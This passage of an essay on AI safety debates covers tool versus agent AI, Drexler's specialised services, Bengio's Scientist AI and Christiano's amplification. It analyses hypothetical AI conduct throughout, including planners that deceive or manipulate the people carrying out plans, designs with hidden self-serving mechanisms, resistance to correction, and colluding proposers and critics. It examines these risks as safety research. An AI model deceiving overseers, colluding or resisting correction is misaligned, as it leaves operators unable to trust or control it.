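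Yudkowsky's examples show that when a program chooses its explanation by the predicted effect on the reader, explaining becomes an action, and the program is searching for ways to influence a person. They don't refute Karnofsky's claim that a route planner wants nothing. Google Maps avoids the problem because it follows a fixed procedure, drawing a line on a map, and users already know what roads are. A design with hundreds of thousands of parts has no such ready-made display, so something has to select what people see. The tool could use a fixed rule for this too, but the rule might leave out what matters. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not made much progress in saying exactly what people gain by having a human approve a machine's suggestion.

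### Planning for situations that are not real

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the question with a more careful example. Ngo imagined a system that takes a description of a situation, real or imaginary, and a goal, and writes a plan for getting from one to the other. Such a system reasons about consequences, but Ngo thought it differed from an agent that chooses what to say to achieve its own goals in its actual situation.

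Yudkowsky agreed that this hypothetical planner was a coherent idea and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that training would reliably produce it, because a system trained to plan for hypothetical situations might come to care about more than those, just as humans came to care about more than reproduction. He added that a text that would kill or corrupt its operators in the imagined situation might do the same to real ones. His main point was that somebody could describe the actual world to the planner as its hypothetical situation. The planner would then be the dangerous consequentialist people had feared, without having acquired any new drive.

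How far this is true depends on what the planner scores. Let *p* be a plan, S the score on results and *q(p)* the probability that people carry *p* out after reading it. Two possible scoring rules are

A(p) = E[S | p is carried out]

B(p) = q(p) · E[S | p is carried out]

where B assumes that S is zero if nobody acts. Suppose a frank plan would succeed 90 per cent of the time, but its contents are so alarming that readers would adopt it only 30 per cent of the time. A flattering plan would succeed 80 per cent of the time and readers would adopt it 70 per cent of the time. Rule A prefers the frank plan, by 0.9 to 0.8. Rule B prefers the flattering one, by 0.56 to 0.27.

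A planner that follows rule A doesn't start following rule B when it is given a description of the real world, so it still gains nothing by making its plans attractive. To that extent Ngo's distinction holds despite Yudkowsky's point, but it protects people only until they start carrying out the plan. If the surest way to melt every GPU includes disabling those who would object, the planner will favour a plan that includes that step. The plan's success also depends on the people carrying it out, so falsely telling technicians that they are making a vaccine may raise its score by keeping them from quitting halfway.

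Developers would also find it hard to train a planner on rule A. They can't carry out thousands of plans for reshaping the world to see which succeed, so they would probably reward plans that people approve of, which would move the training towards rule B.

### Ninety-nine per cent of the effort

Ngo next described a plan as having a cooperative part, which helps the people who carry it out, and an adversarial part, which works against them. He suggested training the planner to minimise the adversarial part, perhaps by letting only the broad details of its plans through. He agreed that the two parts were not separable or different in kind, but thought one might be much larger than the other. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part and hoping to keep only the Good Part.

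Ngo then asked whether training could make a system just clever enough to do research beyond human ability spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanosystems while spending 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. He said the fraction would have to be so small that the system never completes the thought that some action would kill them.

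The percentage is a poor measure of the danger. If the design takes as much thinking as a thousand years of expert work, 1 per cent of it is ten years, which is plenty of time to plan a deception. However, ten years of thought split into a million five-minute episodes, with no memory from one to the next, may never produce a plan. In the first session, Ngo had imagined a similar agent that does experiments well for hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week or a month, because nobody trained it to have a long memory.

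Yudkowsky thought limiting attention was a sensible way to reduce danger, but he did not think all such tactics together would make a pivotal act safe. Traces of past events in the data could carry information past the limit. He also recalled that TransformerXL, a language model, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and then handled about 4,000. After seeing it generalise tenfold, he would not have been surprised by a hundredfold. Ngo would have been a little surprised, but assumed it would happen eventually.

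Ngo also suggested a planner that gives only a short, high-level description of a plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could build a very safe one, a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He argued that if a useful short plan was hard to find, the system that found it must have understood many complicated things about reality, and is very dangerous unless it was aiming exactly where people hoped. He thought an easily found plan couldn't save the world, because people would already be following it if it could.

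This dilemma does not cover answers that are hard to find but easy to check. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He had worked on Sundays for years to find the factors, but anyone can confirm the product by hand in an afternoon. An untrustworthy machine could supply such an answer without putting anyone at risk. Whether people can safely use a design therefore depends partly on whether they can check it.

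### A file nobody can check

Shah and Yudkowsky discussed what a nanotechnological design would look like. Yudkowsky complained that optimists speak so abstractly that they can picture an AI writing recipes for protein factories when asked how powerful it is, then picture it giving a hint to a mathematician when asked how safe it is. He preferred to talk about megabytes of instructions that direct small manipulators to place trillions of atoms, and that nobody could possibly check.

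If the file is 5 megabytes long and each instruction takes 20 bytes, it holds 250,000 instructions. One person spending a minute on each and working 2,000 hours a year would finish in about two years, so a team could read the whole file quite quickly. But a machine's behaviour depends on how its parts affect one another, and checking each of the roughly 31 billion pairs of instructions for a minute would take one person about 260,000 years. Engineers manage large designs by building them from modules whose interactions they understand, but nothing steers a search towards such modules unless somebody scores it for producing them.

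People could also test the product. A commenter on Ngo and Yudkowsky's transcript proposed trying designs in simulations and isolated environments, and telling the designer little beyond physics and chemistry. These tests would reveal many ordinary faults, but they might miss behaviour that begins only in sunlight or after the machines have made a billion copies of themselves. However, a designer that knew nothing about laboratories or people could include such behaviour only by accident.

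Such a file could do harm even if the system has no desires and the score has no mistake. The designer's model of chemistry may be wrong, so that machines meant to stop after ten generations keep copying themselves. Or the owners may want to kill people, and the file may be exactly what they wanted. When Shah suggested in a draft that narrow systems might save the world but could not destroy it, because humans would carry out only the good plans, Ngo disowned the idea. He thought plenty of humans would be willing to do things that could destroy the world. Restricting a system to writing helps in these cases only by giving a careful owner time to run tests.

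A badly specified score can also cause harm even if the machine has no desires. Suppose the score measures how many GPUs a design melts and at what cost, but leaves out a by-product that damages lungs. If the best harmless design scores 90 and a poisonous one scores 95, the search returns the poisonous one. Reviewers can reject it if they think to test the by-product. It is harder to protect against a score that includes the reviewers' approval, because the search then favours designs that look safe to them. To find such designs, the machine needs a model of the reviewers, but it doesn't need any aim that lasts after the design is written.

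Other harms require something like a persistent desire. For example, the file might include a hidden mechanism that later builds computers for the system to run on, even though the developers specified the score correctly and the mechanism doesn't raise it. The system must then have been pursuing something other than its assigned task, probably throughout the file and in its answers to questions about it. Its earlier good behaviour would be weak evidence against this. Soares told Shah that a weak young AI might accept correction because it is built to, because its goals are good, or because it calculates that accepting serves its own goals better than risking a shutdown.

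Shah pressed Soares on whether the danger depends on such a desire. He asked whether a more intelligent Soares could write a plan that helped an alien civilisation improve its world and that the aliens remained free to correct. Soares said he would be capable of helping but not motivated to. Shah concluded that the danger arises only if the plan's writer is badly motivated, and he did not see why a well-motivated writer should be so hard to build. Soares answered that aiming a powerful optimiser is the hard part, but agreed that one that did nothing except produce correctable plans for a given goal would mostly solve the problem.

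This exchange considerably narrows the fourth premise. Soares was claiming that nobody knows how to get a writer that reliably produces safe plans, not that every strong plan is dangerous no matter who writes it. Yudkowsky argued that developers can't ask a system for a billion nanosystems and mark the ones that wiped out humanity as bad, because the first bad one would kill the people doing the marking. They would have to train on weaker, safer tasks and hope that the good behaviour carries over. He expected the problem-solving to carry over but not the willingness to accept correction. Shah thought there was no great reason to be confident either way.

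### Plans chosen at random

Instrumental convergence can apply to the planner or to its plans. Unlike an agent with goals of its own, a planner that follows rule A gains nothing from staying on after it prints its answer. But its plans may still include resisting shutdown or taking resources, because a project is more likely to succeed if nobody can stop it.

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI imagined drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as whole-brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain. Bensinger argued that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone, even though no evil mind had written it. He located the danger in the kind of plan that succeeds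 at such a task.

The thought experiment supports the claim that a plan can be deadly even if whatever produced it wants nothing. Its estimate of how often this happens is less well supported. A preference for short plans favours those that hand most of the work to a powerful machine, since "build a strong optimiser and tell it to do this" is much shorter than a detailed research programme. But a plan can also be short because it relies on things that already exist, such as laboratories, power stations and the people who run them. Keeping those people alive helps such a plan succeed, at least until the work is done.

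No actual system would draw plans in this way either. If *w(p)* is the probability that a system writes plan *p*, then

P(harm | success) = Σ w(p), over plans that succeed and do harm, ÷ Σ w(p), over all plans that succeed

The answer depends on *w* as well as on the space of plans. Suppose only one successful plan in a thousand is safe. If a trained system is a million times as likely to write any given safe plan as any given harmful one, then about 99.9 per cent of its successful plans will be safe. Training changes probabilities by far more than a factor of a million when it turns random letters into English sentences. But people can recognise English, and they may be unable to recognise a safe plan. Bensinger's argument therefore explains why success alone is no evidence of safety, but it can't replace an account of which plans training would make likely.

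### Whether partial safety is enough

Shah thought that restricting a system to writing plans would raise the level of intelligence at which the problem leads to extinction, though he did not claim it would solve the problem. Written plans could kill everyone only if they were so complicated that the people carrying them out didn't realise they were heading for an outcome they didn't want. An agent acting by itself would not face this constraint. This difference is one reason he thought partial safeguards might last long enough for a pivotal act.

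Restricting a system to writing designs is worthwhile if it raises at all the level of ability at which the system becomes deadly. It is enough by itself only if that level ends up above the level a pivotal act needs. Yudkowsky thought it would not. He told Shah that leaving plans unexecuted is no significant improvement if they are meant to be powerful enough, in human hands, to save the world, and that a system whose plans are too weak for that might as well be a rock. This reply assumes that any design powerful enough to be decisive is also too complicated for people to foresee its consequences. The 5-megabyte file makes that assumption reasonable for nanosystems, but it would fail if there were a decisive design that people could check as easily as they can multiply Cole's two factors.

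P and D also depend on what other help people have. Shah suggested using AI to make other networks easier to understand. An AI assistant might give the parts of a network understandable names, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky had a list of similar ideas and expected about 5 per cent of them to work. He also thought that better insight would only give people stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, with no way to stop the planning. If the system only writes designs, however, people could act on that evidence by refusing to build from the file. They would lose the design, and competitors might carry on, but they would survive that attempt.

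### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a more thorough separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want to build a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it or pleasing people. One part generates theories to account for the data, and another uses them to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty. Ideally, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x*, given data D, would be

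P(y | x, D) = Σ P(θ | D) · P(y | x, θ)

where θ runs over the theories. For example, suppose that a theory with 90 per cent support puts the risk from a new molecule at 0.1 per cent, and a rival with 10 per cent support puts it at 30 per cent. The combined estimate is about 3 per cent. A system that relied only on its favourite theory would understate the danger thirtyfold. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using such a system to help researchers, and as a guardrail that blocks another AI's proposed action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the approach.

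A Scientist AI that only answered questions would have no incentive to make its answers persuasive, because its training would reward correct probabilities. It would be more limited than the hypothetical planner, which still has to pick a plan. But it would produce a design only if somebody used it to search for one. A user could write a short program that proposes millions of assembly files, asks the AI how likely each is to work and keeps the best. Together, the program and the AI would do what Yudkowsky calls consequentialist search, although neither has goals.

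The program can also check files for harm and discard risky ones, which is an advantage over a planner with a single fixed score. But a strong search will tend to find the mistakes in the harm estimates. If a million files would work, 100 of them are dangerous, and the check misses one dangerous file in a hundred, then one dangerous file gets through. Someone who picked at random from the files that passed would almost certainly avoid it. But if that file works best, perhaps because its machines are harder to stop, a search for the most effective design will always choose it. A cautious user could give up some performance and pick at random from the files that are good enough.

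### Whether people would settle for a tool

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools even if tools are safer. One of his reasons is that a system that waits for a human to approve each action is slower and more expensive than one that acts on its own. Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2012, noting that computers reallocate memory without human approval and that trading programs place orders within microseconds. Gwern's other reason is that agents should be more intelligent, because they can learn to choose which calculations to run, which data to collect and which experiments to try.

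Karnofsky had already considered a race for power, in which programmers release an agent to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that people reckless enough to do this would also ignore any theory about how to make agents safe, so security measures would be needed to stop them. This is a good answer to the claim that research on safe agents should take priority, but it doesn't show that tools can compete with agents. The same objection applies to Eric Drexler's later proposal to separate design from action.

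The economic argument is weaker for engineering design than for trading. If building a machine takes six months, a week of human review adds about 4 per cent to the time. Gwern's argument about learning is more serious here, because inventing nanotechnology would probably take many experiments whose results determine what to try next. Karnofsky's tool would recommend each experiment and wait for approval. If it needed 10,000 experiments in sequence and each approval took an hour, the approvals alone would take about 14 months, even with reviewers working around the clock. On Yudkowsky's forecast, that delay could use up the first developers' whole lead over their rivals, so they would be under heavy pressure to let the system run the experiments itself.

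## Dividing design among specialised services

Even with a person between the design and the laboratory, one system still does all the thinking behind the design. Eric Drexler, whose book gave Yudkowsky his picture of nanotechnology, wanted to divide up the thinking as well. According to the fifth premise, dividing it either fails to produce a decisive design or recreates the general reasoner. Drexler has argued at book length that neither has to happen.

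### What a service is

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) collects documents he had shared since 2016, largely in response to people in AI safety who pictured advanced AI as a single agent with its own plans. He preferred to start from the tasks people want done. He defines a service as an AI system that does a bounded task with bounded resources, then delivers a result. His standard example is translation, where the system receives a sentence, returns it in another language, and is finished. A very good translator might need to know a lot about chemistry, history and human motives, but it would use this knowledge only to translate the text it is given.

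Drexler thought an AI system could know almost anything and still do only its task. He counted limits on knowledge among the available safeguards, but did not rely on keeping systems ignorant of people. This makes his view easier to reconcile with language models, which learn about people long before they become good at engineering.

Together, the services could do whatever an AGI could do. Some of them would develop new services, so if no existing system could do a job, a development service would build one that could, test it and release it as a fixed product. Drexler thought people tend to confuse learning with competence because the same human brain learns and does the work. An engineer who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems, and a released AI system can likewise do its job without ever learning anything new.

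Drexler's scheme therefore keeps the ability to learn new domains, but puts it in the development services instead of the systems that people use. Yudkowsky thought this ability helped to set a dangerous AI apart from a chess program.

### Optimisation as a constraint

Yudkowsky located the danger in strong search. Drexler argued that strong optimisation for a bounded task can make a system safer by removing everything the task doesn't need. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and a bus will never set a speed record. If K is the set of capabilities a system has, B(K) how well it does its task and C(K) what the capabilities cost to run, developers can train it to maximise

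B(K) − λC(K)

where λ is the weight they put on cost. A capability that costs something and doesn't help with the task lowers the total, so training should remove it. Drexler added that developers could set λ higher than the real price of computing to make the system leaner than economics requires.

The same expression shows when this pressure would favour a general reasoner. Suppose, with invented figures, that designing a machine takes five kinds of planning. A specialised planner for each uses 3 units of resources, while one general planner that does all five just as well uses 10. Developers who optimise each task separately will choose the specialised planners, since each uses 3 units rather than 10, but those who optimise the whole job will choose the general planner, since it uses 10 units rather than 15. Raising λ strengthens that second preference. So the constraint Drexler described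 depends on people drawing narrow boundaries around tasks before they optimise.

Drexler also used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that intelligence doesn't bring lasting goals with it. The thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. If that is right, a very intelligent system could have the goal of finishing one design by Friday on a fixed budget. It would gain nothing from surviving beyond Friday or acquiring more computers than the budget allows. Drexler concluded that instrumental convergence applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration, and that practical tasks rarely need such goals.

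However, a task needs limits on time and resources as well as a narrow subject. Drexler recalled the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess might turn every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. Moreover, the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, whereas Yudkowsky's forecast is about which ones training will produce first. Drexler replies to the forecast that planning beyond the task wastes computing, so training will suppress it. This is convincing for a system that constantly schemes during training, but less so for a disposition that uses almost no computing because it is rarely active.

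Drexler has since returned to the question of motives in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), where he pointed out that every intelligence people had known came from biological evolution, and that this shaped their intuitions about intelligence. Ngo had made a narrower version of this point to Yudkowsky about the human desire for power.

### Separate roles for capable models

By 2023, language models could write plans on almost any subject, and Drexler adapted his scheme to them. In *The Open Agency Model*, he proposed that people give a goal to several generative models, which would write a variety of plans. Other models would criticise and compare these plans, and people would use the comparisons to choose one. Separate agents would then carry out its steps, each with a schedule and a budget. Further systems would monitor the results and help people revise the plan. A model that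 proposed a plan would not execute it, and would have to write it in a form that other systems could read.

Drexler stressed that he was dividing roles, and that one very capable model could in principle fill any or all of them. This partly avoids the third premise. Even if every system good enough to design nanosystems turns out to be a general reasoner, people could still use such systems in separate roles. Safety would then depend much more on the relationships between the roles, because no component would be too limited to be dangerous.

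One of these relationships is between an adviser and the person taking the advice. Drexler had already argued in 2019 for scoring advice by rule A from the previous section. That rule ignores how likely people are to follow the advice, so it gives the adviser no reason to manipulate them. He admitted that competition between developers could still lead them to build manipulative advisers, since the most popular adviser may be the most seductive one.

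Proposers and critics might conspire, but Drexler thought collusion was easy to prevent. It is most likely when there are few AIs, when they are similar and when they interact repeatedly. Developers can use many systems with different training and conflicting objectives, give each only the information its task requires, and start each without memory of earlier bargains. Good engineers would often do these things anyway to get better answers. Drexler later remarked that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among humans.

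Critics can also fail together without colluding. If each of ten critics has an even chance of spotting a hidden danger and their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. But if all the critics share a blind spot that covers 5 per cent of dangers, they will miss at least 5 per cent, however many of them there are. Language models trained on much the same text may well share blind spots. Using diverse systems, as Drexler advises, is the right remedy, but it is harder when a few companies make all the best models.

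### A molecular clamp, stage by stage

Drexler chose engineering design as a test of his scheme because a good design system seems to have every trait people fear in an AI. It models the outside world, makes plans and talks to people. He sketched a system in which one service discusses the requirements with the client, another turns them into formal specifications, and others generate, simulate and score candidates. Human engineers organise the work in much the same way, and he argued that a single opaque agent would still have to do these tasks, but hidden from view.

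Suppose a laboratory wants a protein clamp that grips a particular small molecule in water and releases it under blue light. Such clamps might eventually hold parts on a molecular assembly line.

The work starts with a specification. A chemist describes the clamp, and a language service turns the description into requirements, such as how tightly the clamp must grip and how quickly it must let go. This service has to model chemistry and, to some extent, the chemist. If she forgets to say that the clamp must survive at room temperature, the service should notice and ask her about it. The chemist decides what to request next.

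Another service then generates perhaps 10,000 candidate proteins. It needs a model of which chains of amino acids fold into which shapes and which shapes fit the molecule. It does not need information about the chemist, because the specification defines its task.

The simulation service predicts how each candidate will behave. A fast predictor might rank all 10,000, and then a slow simulation of moving atoms would examine the best 200. The service needs a model of atoms and an estimate of its own errors. It doesn't choose a question either, because a fixed rule determines which candidates go forward.

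Choosing an experiment calls for a different kind of model, one of what the laboratory doesn't yet know. Let θ stand for the unknown facts, e for an experiment and y for its result. A standard rule is to choose the experiment with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty:

H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, e)]

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the first clamps fail, and the service gives a 60 per cent chance that they don't fold and a 40 per cent chance that they fold but don't grip. A test that reliably detects folding would provide 0.97 bits of information. Repeating the grip test would provide none, because the clamps will fail it either way. The service can therefore choose the next test by itself, without a model of anything outside the test tube. But it can only choose tests to distinguish between explanations that somebody has given it. If the blue light is destroying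 the protein and that possibility isn't on the list, a test the formula recommends could reveal it only by chance.

In the next stage, synthesis, a service orders DNA and writes instructions for the laboratory's machines, so it must model equipment, stock and prices. It should also check the order against lists of dangerous sequences. It may report that a step is impossible, but others decide what to do instead.

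Revision is the hardest stage to bound. If every clamp fails, someone must decide whether to run another round, relax the specification or give up on proteins. Perhaps light was the wrong trigger and a change in acidity would work better. Whoever decides must consider that every earlier stage may have been aimed at the wrong question. This stage includes much of what Yudkowsky thought an inventor of nanotechnology would have to do, such as discarding old generalisations and finding new questions.

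In Drexler's scheme, people would make these decisions with the help of AI advisers. This is easy for one clamp, but a nanosystem might have 5,000 different parts. If each part took ten rounds, with a half-hour decision in each, the total would be 25,000 hours, or about six months of work for 25 people. That is manageable if the parts are independent. But a change to the clamp may alter the arm that holds it and the track underneath, so people could not decide on each part separately. They would be strongly tempted to hand revision to a single AI that can consider the whole machine at once.

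### The overseer

Ngo had identified this weak point in January 2019 in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, written after several conversations with Drexler. He agreed that AI services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

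Ngo argued that combining modules to do unfamiliar tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. A service trained to do this would need superhuman planning ability and would have to run long enough to carry out and monitor complicated plans. If this overseer had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo expected Drexler to answer that the overseer could also consist of bounded services. In that case, he thought, their real disagreement was over how well such a divided overseer could compete.

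His own essay was an example of a task that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and the impression kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand a high-level idea and pass it to another that wrote the essay. He accepted that AGI might well have modules, but he objected to requiring people to specify what each module does and how the modules communicate, because systems that learn their own internal structure usually do better. Without that requirement, he pointed out, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other general intelligence.

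Drexler's answer draws on how organisations work. No individual can design and build an airliner, but a company can, and its managers don't need to know everything its engineers know. Running a chemical plant takes some understanding of chemistry, finance and machinery, but that understanding overlaps only partly with what the specialists know. Drexler expected AI systems to divide labour for the same reasons. Such companies are good evidence that coordination doesn't require one mind to do all the work, but not that coordination is a narrow skill, since their managers are general reasoners.

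Drexler also described a translation system built at Google in which one component sent pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks were not assigned specialities but developed them during training. This shows that division of labour can be efficient even inside a single task. However, the specialities were peculiar, so the example also supports Ngo's claim that the best way to divide a task may be one that people wouldn't think of.

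Some coordination may be quite simple. Drexler suggested representing tasks and services as lists of numbers, or vectors, so that a system could find the service closest to a given task. If q represents the task and k a service, a common measure of closeness is

q · k / (|q| |k|)

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. Search engines and shops already match queries to products in this way. It would work well for sending a candidate clamp to the right simulator. At the revision stage it would be much less useful, because the difficulty there is deciding what the task is.

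Ngo also argued that if many services need the same abilities, it would be more efficient to put those abilities in one system, especially if the system could learn new tasks as fast as people do. He expected companies to remove people who slow things down, such as a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. A reader who defended *The Open Agency Model* estimated that running several models to check one another would take ten to twenty times as much hardware. This might be tolerable in molecular design, because laboratories are expensive. If computing makes up 1 per cent of a project's cost, multiplying it by twenty adds only 19 per cent to the total. Where computing is most of the cost, the same increase could put a company out of business.

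Drexler thought the incentives to build unified agents were surprisingly weak, because services could supply the results people want. But he also wrote that somebody will probably build such agents unless others prevent it, since many researchers have long dreamed of it. He hoped that advanced services would arrive first and that people would use them for security. Ngo did not want to rely on the world coordinating to stop anyone from building an agent, and he expected unified agents to eventually overtake the services.

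### One consequentialist made of many parts

Even if no single service is dangerous, the services together may pursue a goal as persistently as one agent would. The clamp project selects outputs for their consequences, since it keeps revising its proteins until one grips and lets go. Soares would call the whole loop, including the chemist, a plan.

Drexler replied that a group of rational agents doesn't have to behave like one rational agent, as majority voting shows. Suppose three critics rank designs X, Y and Z from best to worst. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, and a group that traded by majority vote could go through the same losing cycle of trades as the man with the oranges.

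A set of services does not automatically form a coherent agent. In a design system, this lack of coherence is a defect, and developers would want to repair it by giving one decision-maker the final say. Drexler's scheme gives that role to a person, while Ngo forecasts that it will eventually pass to an AI with an open-ended instruction, such as to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

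A group can also be hard to stop without being coherent. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* observed that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies can be notoriously resistant to changes in their goals, and that good people can make up a badly behaved company. Drexler had similarly acknowledged that economies tend to gain resources and preserve themselves, because the parts of them that do so flourish, but he wrote that this does not give an economy a will. That is true, but an industry may still be hard to halt without one.

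Whether services merge in this harmful way seems to depend a good deal on how developers train them. If the generator's score comes from measured properties of its proteins, deceiving the critic won't raise it. If developers instead train the generator and the critic together, rewarding both whenever a design gets built, the generator will learn to write designs that pass and the critic will learn to pass them, even if neither intends this. The separation Drexler wanted therefore has to exist in the training as well as in how the services are organised. Training the whole system on its final results, which Ngo expected to work best, will tend to erase that separation.

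### What specialised tools have achieved

Protein designers already work somewhat as Drexler described. In 2023, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, a neural network that generates new protein shapes. Researchers added random noise to known protein structures and trained the network to remove it. To make a new shape, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. A separate network then chooses amino acids that should fold into the shape, and AlphaFold 2 checks this by predicting whether they will. The laboratory tried to make binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target, for five targets. It tested fewer than 100 designs for each and found that 19 per cent bound, roughly a hundred times the success rate of its earlier method.

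BindCraft, from Bruno Correia's laboratory in Lausanne and its collaborators, adjusts a sequence until AlphaFold 2 confidently predicts that the protein will bind to the target. The adjustments may exploit AlphaFold's mistakes instead of producing a good binder, which is the kind of failure that worries people about strong search. BindCraft therefore uses a second network to revise part of the sequence, then rechecks the result with a version of AlphaFold trained only on single proteins. Between 10 and 100 per cent of the tested designs worked, depending on the target. Combining a generator with a partly independent check thus worked very well without any model of people.

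AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs released in 2024, covers more of the clamp's simulation stage. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, small molecules and other substances. On a standard test, it placed about three-quarters of small molecules within two ångströms (roughly the width of two atoms) of where experiments had found them. But it predicts static structures, and a clamp has to move.

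In all this work, people decided that binders were worth making, chose the targets, usually picked which part of the surface to aim for, ran the experiments and interpreted the failures. The tools greatly reduced the number of candidates a laboratory had to test.

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) comes closer to open-ended invention. Language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the models then build on the best ones. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about one time in five. It also found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method. People supplied each problem and the code that scored the answers. This limits AlphaEvolve to problems whose answers a computer can score,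 which excludes most questions about new molecular machines.

Researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub tested the coordinating role more directly with the Virtual Lab, in which one general language model, GPT-4o, played a principal investigator, several specialists and a critic. These agents held meetings about designing nanobodies, which are small fragments of antibodies, against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. They decided to modify four known nanobodies and chose three existing protein tools to do it. People set the goal, gave occasional guidance and did the laboratory work, but wrote only about 1 per cent of the words in the discussions. Of the 92 designs, more than 90 per cent could be produced in soluble form, and two showed promising new binding to recent variants.

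The Virtual Lab partly supports both sides. Drexler can point out that a fairly weak model coordinated specialised tools through readable meetings, with separate roles and no sign of a drive for power. In a 2025 essay in his series *AI Prospects*, he described being a generalist as a specialised role. Ngo can point out that the coordinator was still a generalist, as he had predicted. The researchers did not use a narrow service to choose scientific questions, and it isn't clear what such a service would be. The task was also rather easy to coordinate, because the agents were improving existing molecules with existing tools.

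OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 support Ngo's prediction about unified systems more clearly, because the company says most of them came from a single agent rather than a team of specialised services. But proposing a proof and checking it remained separate where Lean did the verification. That separation survives because it takes little effort and improves the product, the sort of reason Drexler gave for expecting his scheme to last. People have less incentive to maintain a separation that only makes a system safer.

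### How far this is from a machine that builds machines

Drexler (2024) argued in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* that deep learning had opened a path to molecular machinery through protein engineering. The tools support the claim that a path exists, but most of the proteins designed with them simply stick to something. Baker's laboratory has also designed protein axles that sit inside protein rings. Images showed the parts in several positions, as one would expect if they turned, but only random jostling moved them. A motor has to turn in one direction and do work, and an assembler would need many motors, clamps and tracks that operate in the right order.

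Nobody has designed a self-copying machine from scratch, with or without AI, and work on bacteria and viruses gives some idea of how far off that is. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reduced a natural bacterium's genome to 473 genes, fewer than in any other organism known to grow on its own in the laboratory. They didn't know what 149 of those genes did. In 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to write about 300 complete genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them worked. But the natural virus they started from has only 11 genes, and the bacterium it infects does the copying.

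A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* thought the first molecular factory would have to come from a long series of experiments, in which people build and test the smallest units before combining them. This process would suit a division into services, because people could measure each unit before going on. But it would take more time than Yudkowsky expected the first developers to have.

Ngo noted that Drexler had also come to advocate "atomically precise manufacturing" rather than self-replicating nanomachines, and saw a clear parallel with Drexler's preference for services over a self-improving AI. A factory can be a set of fixed machines, each doing one operation in a controlled place under human management. Designing it requires a lot of chemistry but hardly any knowledge of how people might fight back. Designing machines that melt every GPU would still require a component that models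 the GPUs' owners, and dividing the work among services would not make that component less dangerous.

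## Dividing design into small supervised steps

Drexler's services divide design by subject, and each service can still be an expert whose reasoning nobody follows. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed dividing it much more finely, into steps small enough for a person to supervise. Copies of one modest model could perform every step, so the steps don't need different experts. Christiano hoped that enough weak steps, properly combined, would produce work far beyond what the people and models performing them could do individually.

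### Amplifying a weak expert

Training requires a measure of how good the work is, which people can't supply for the hardest tasks. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a public transit system. People may be poor judges of a proposed design, and learning from results instead would take about ten years per data point. The problem is worse for a nanosystem, because nobody can check the design by reading it, and testing it by building it could be fatal.

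Their method, iterated amplification, starts with a human expert, H, and an agent in training, X. H answers a hard question by breaking it into smaller ones, giving these to copies of X and combining the replies. Developers then train X to give, by itself, the answer that the whole team gave. If one thinks of this as happening in rounds,

Xₙ₊₁ ≈ Amplify(H, Xₙ)

where Amplify(H, X) is the team made up of H and the copies. At first X replies at random, so H does all the work and X learns to answer whatever H can answer alone. H can then rely on X for those questions and attempt slightly harder ones. To compare two transit designs, H might ask what each would cost. A copy of X would eventually handle that question, having learned from a team that split it into construction and maintenance and looked up similar projects.

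The team doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues thought that X could still learn from ten copies of itself if they did 10 per cent better than one. If ability were a single number and X learned everything the team could do, 25 rounds of such gains would multiply X's ability about elevenfold. If X lost 5 per cent of the team's ability in each round, its ability would only triple, and at 10 per cent X would finish worse than it began. Some loss is likely, because X learns by imitating the team.

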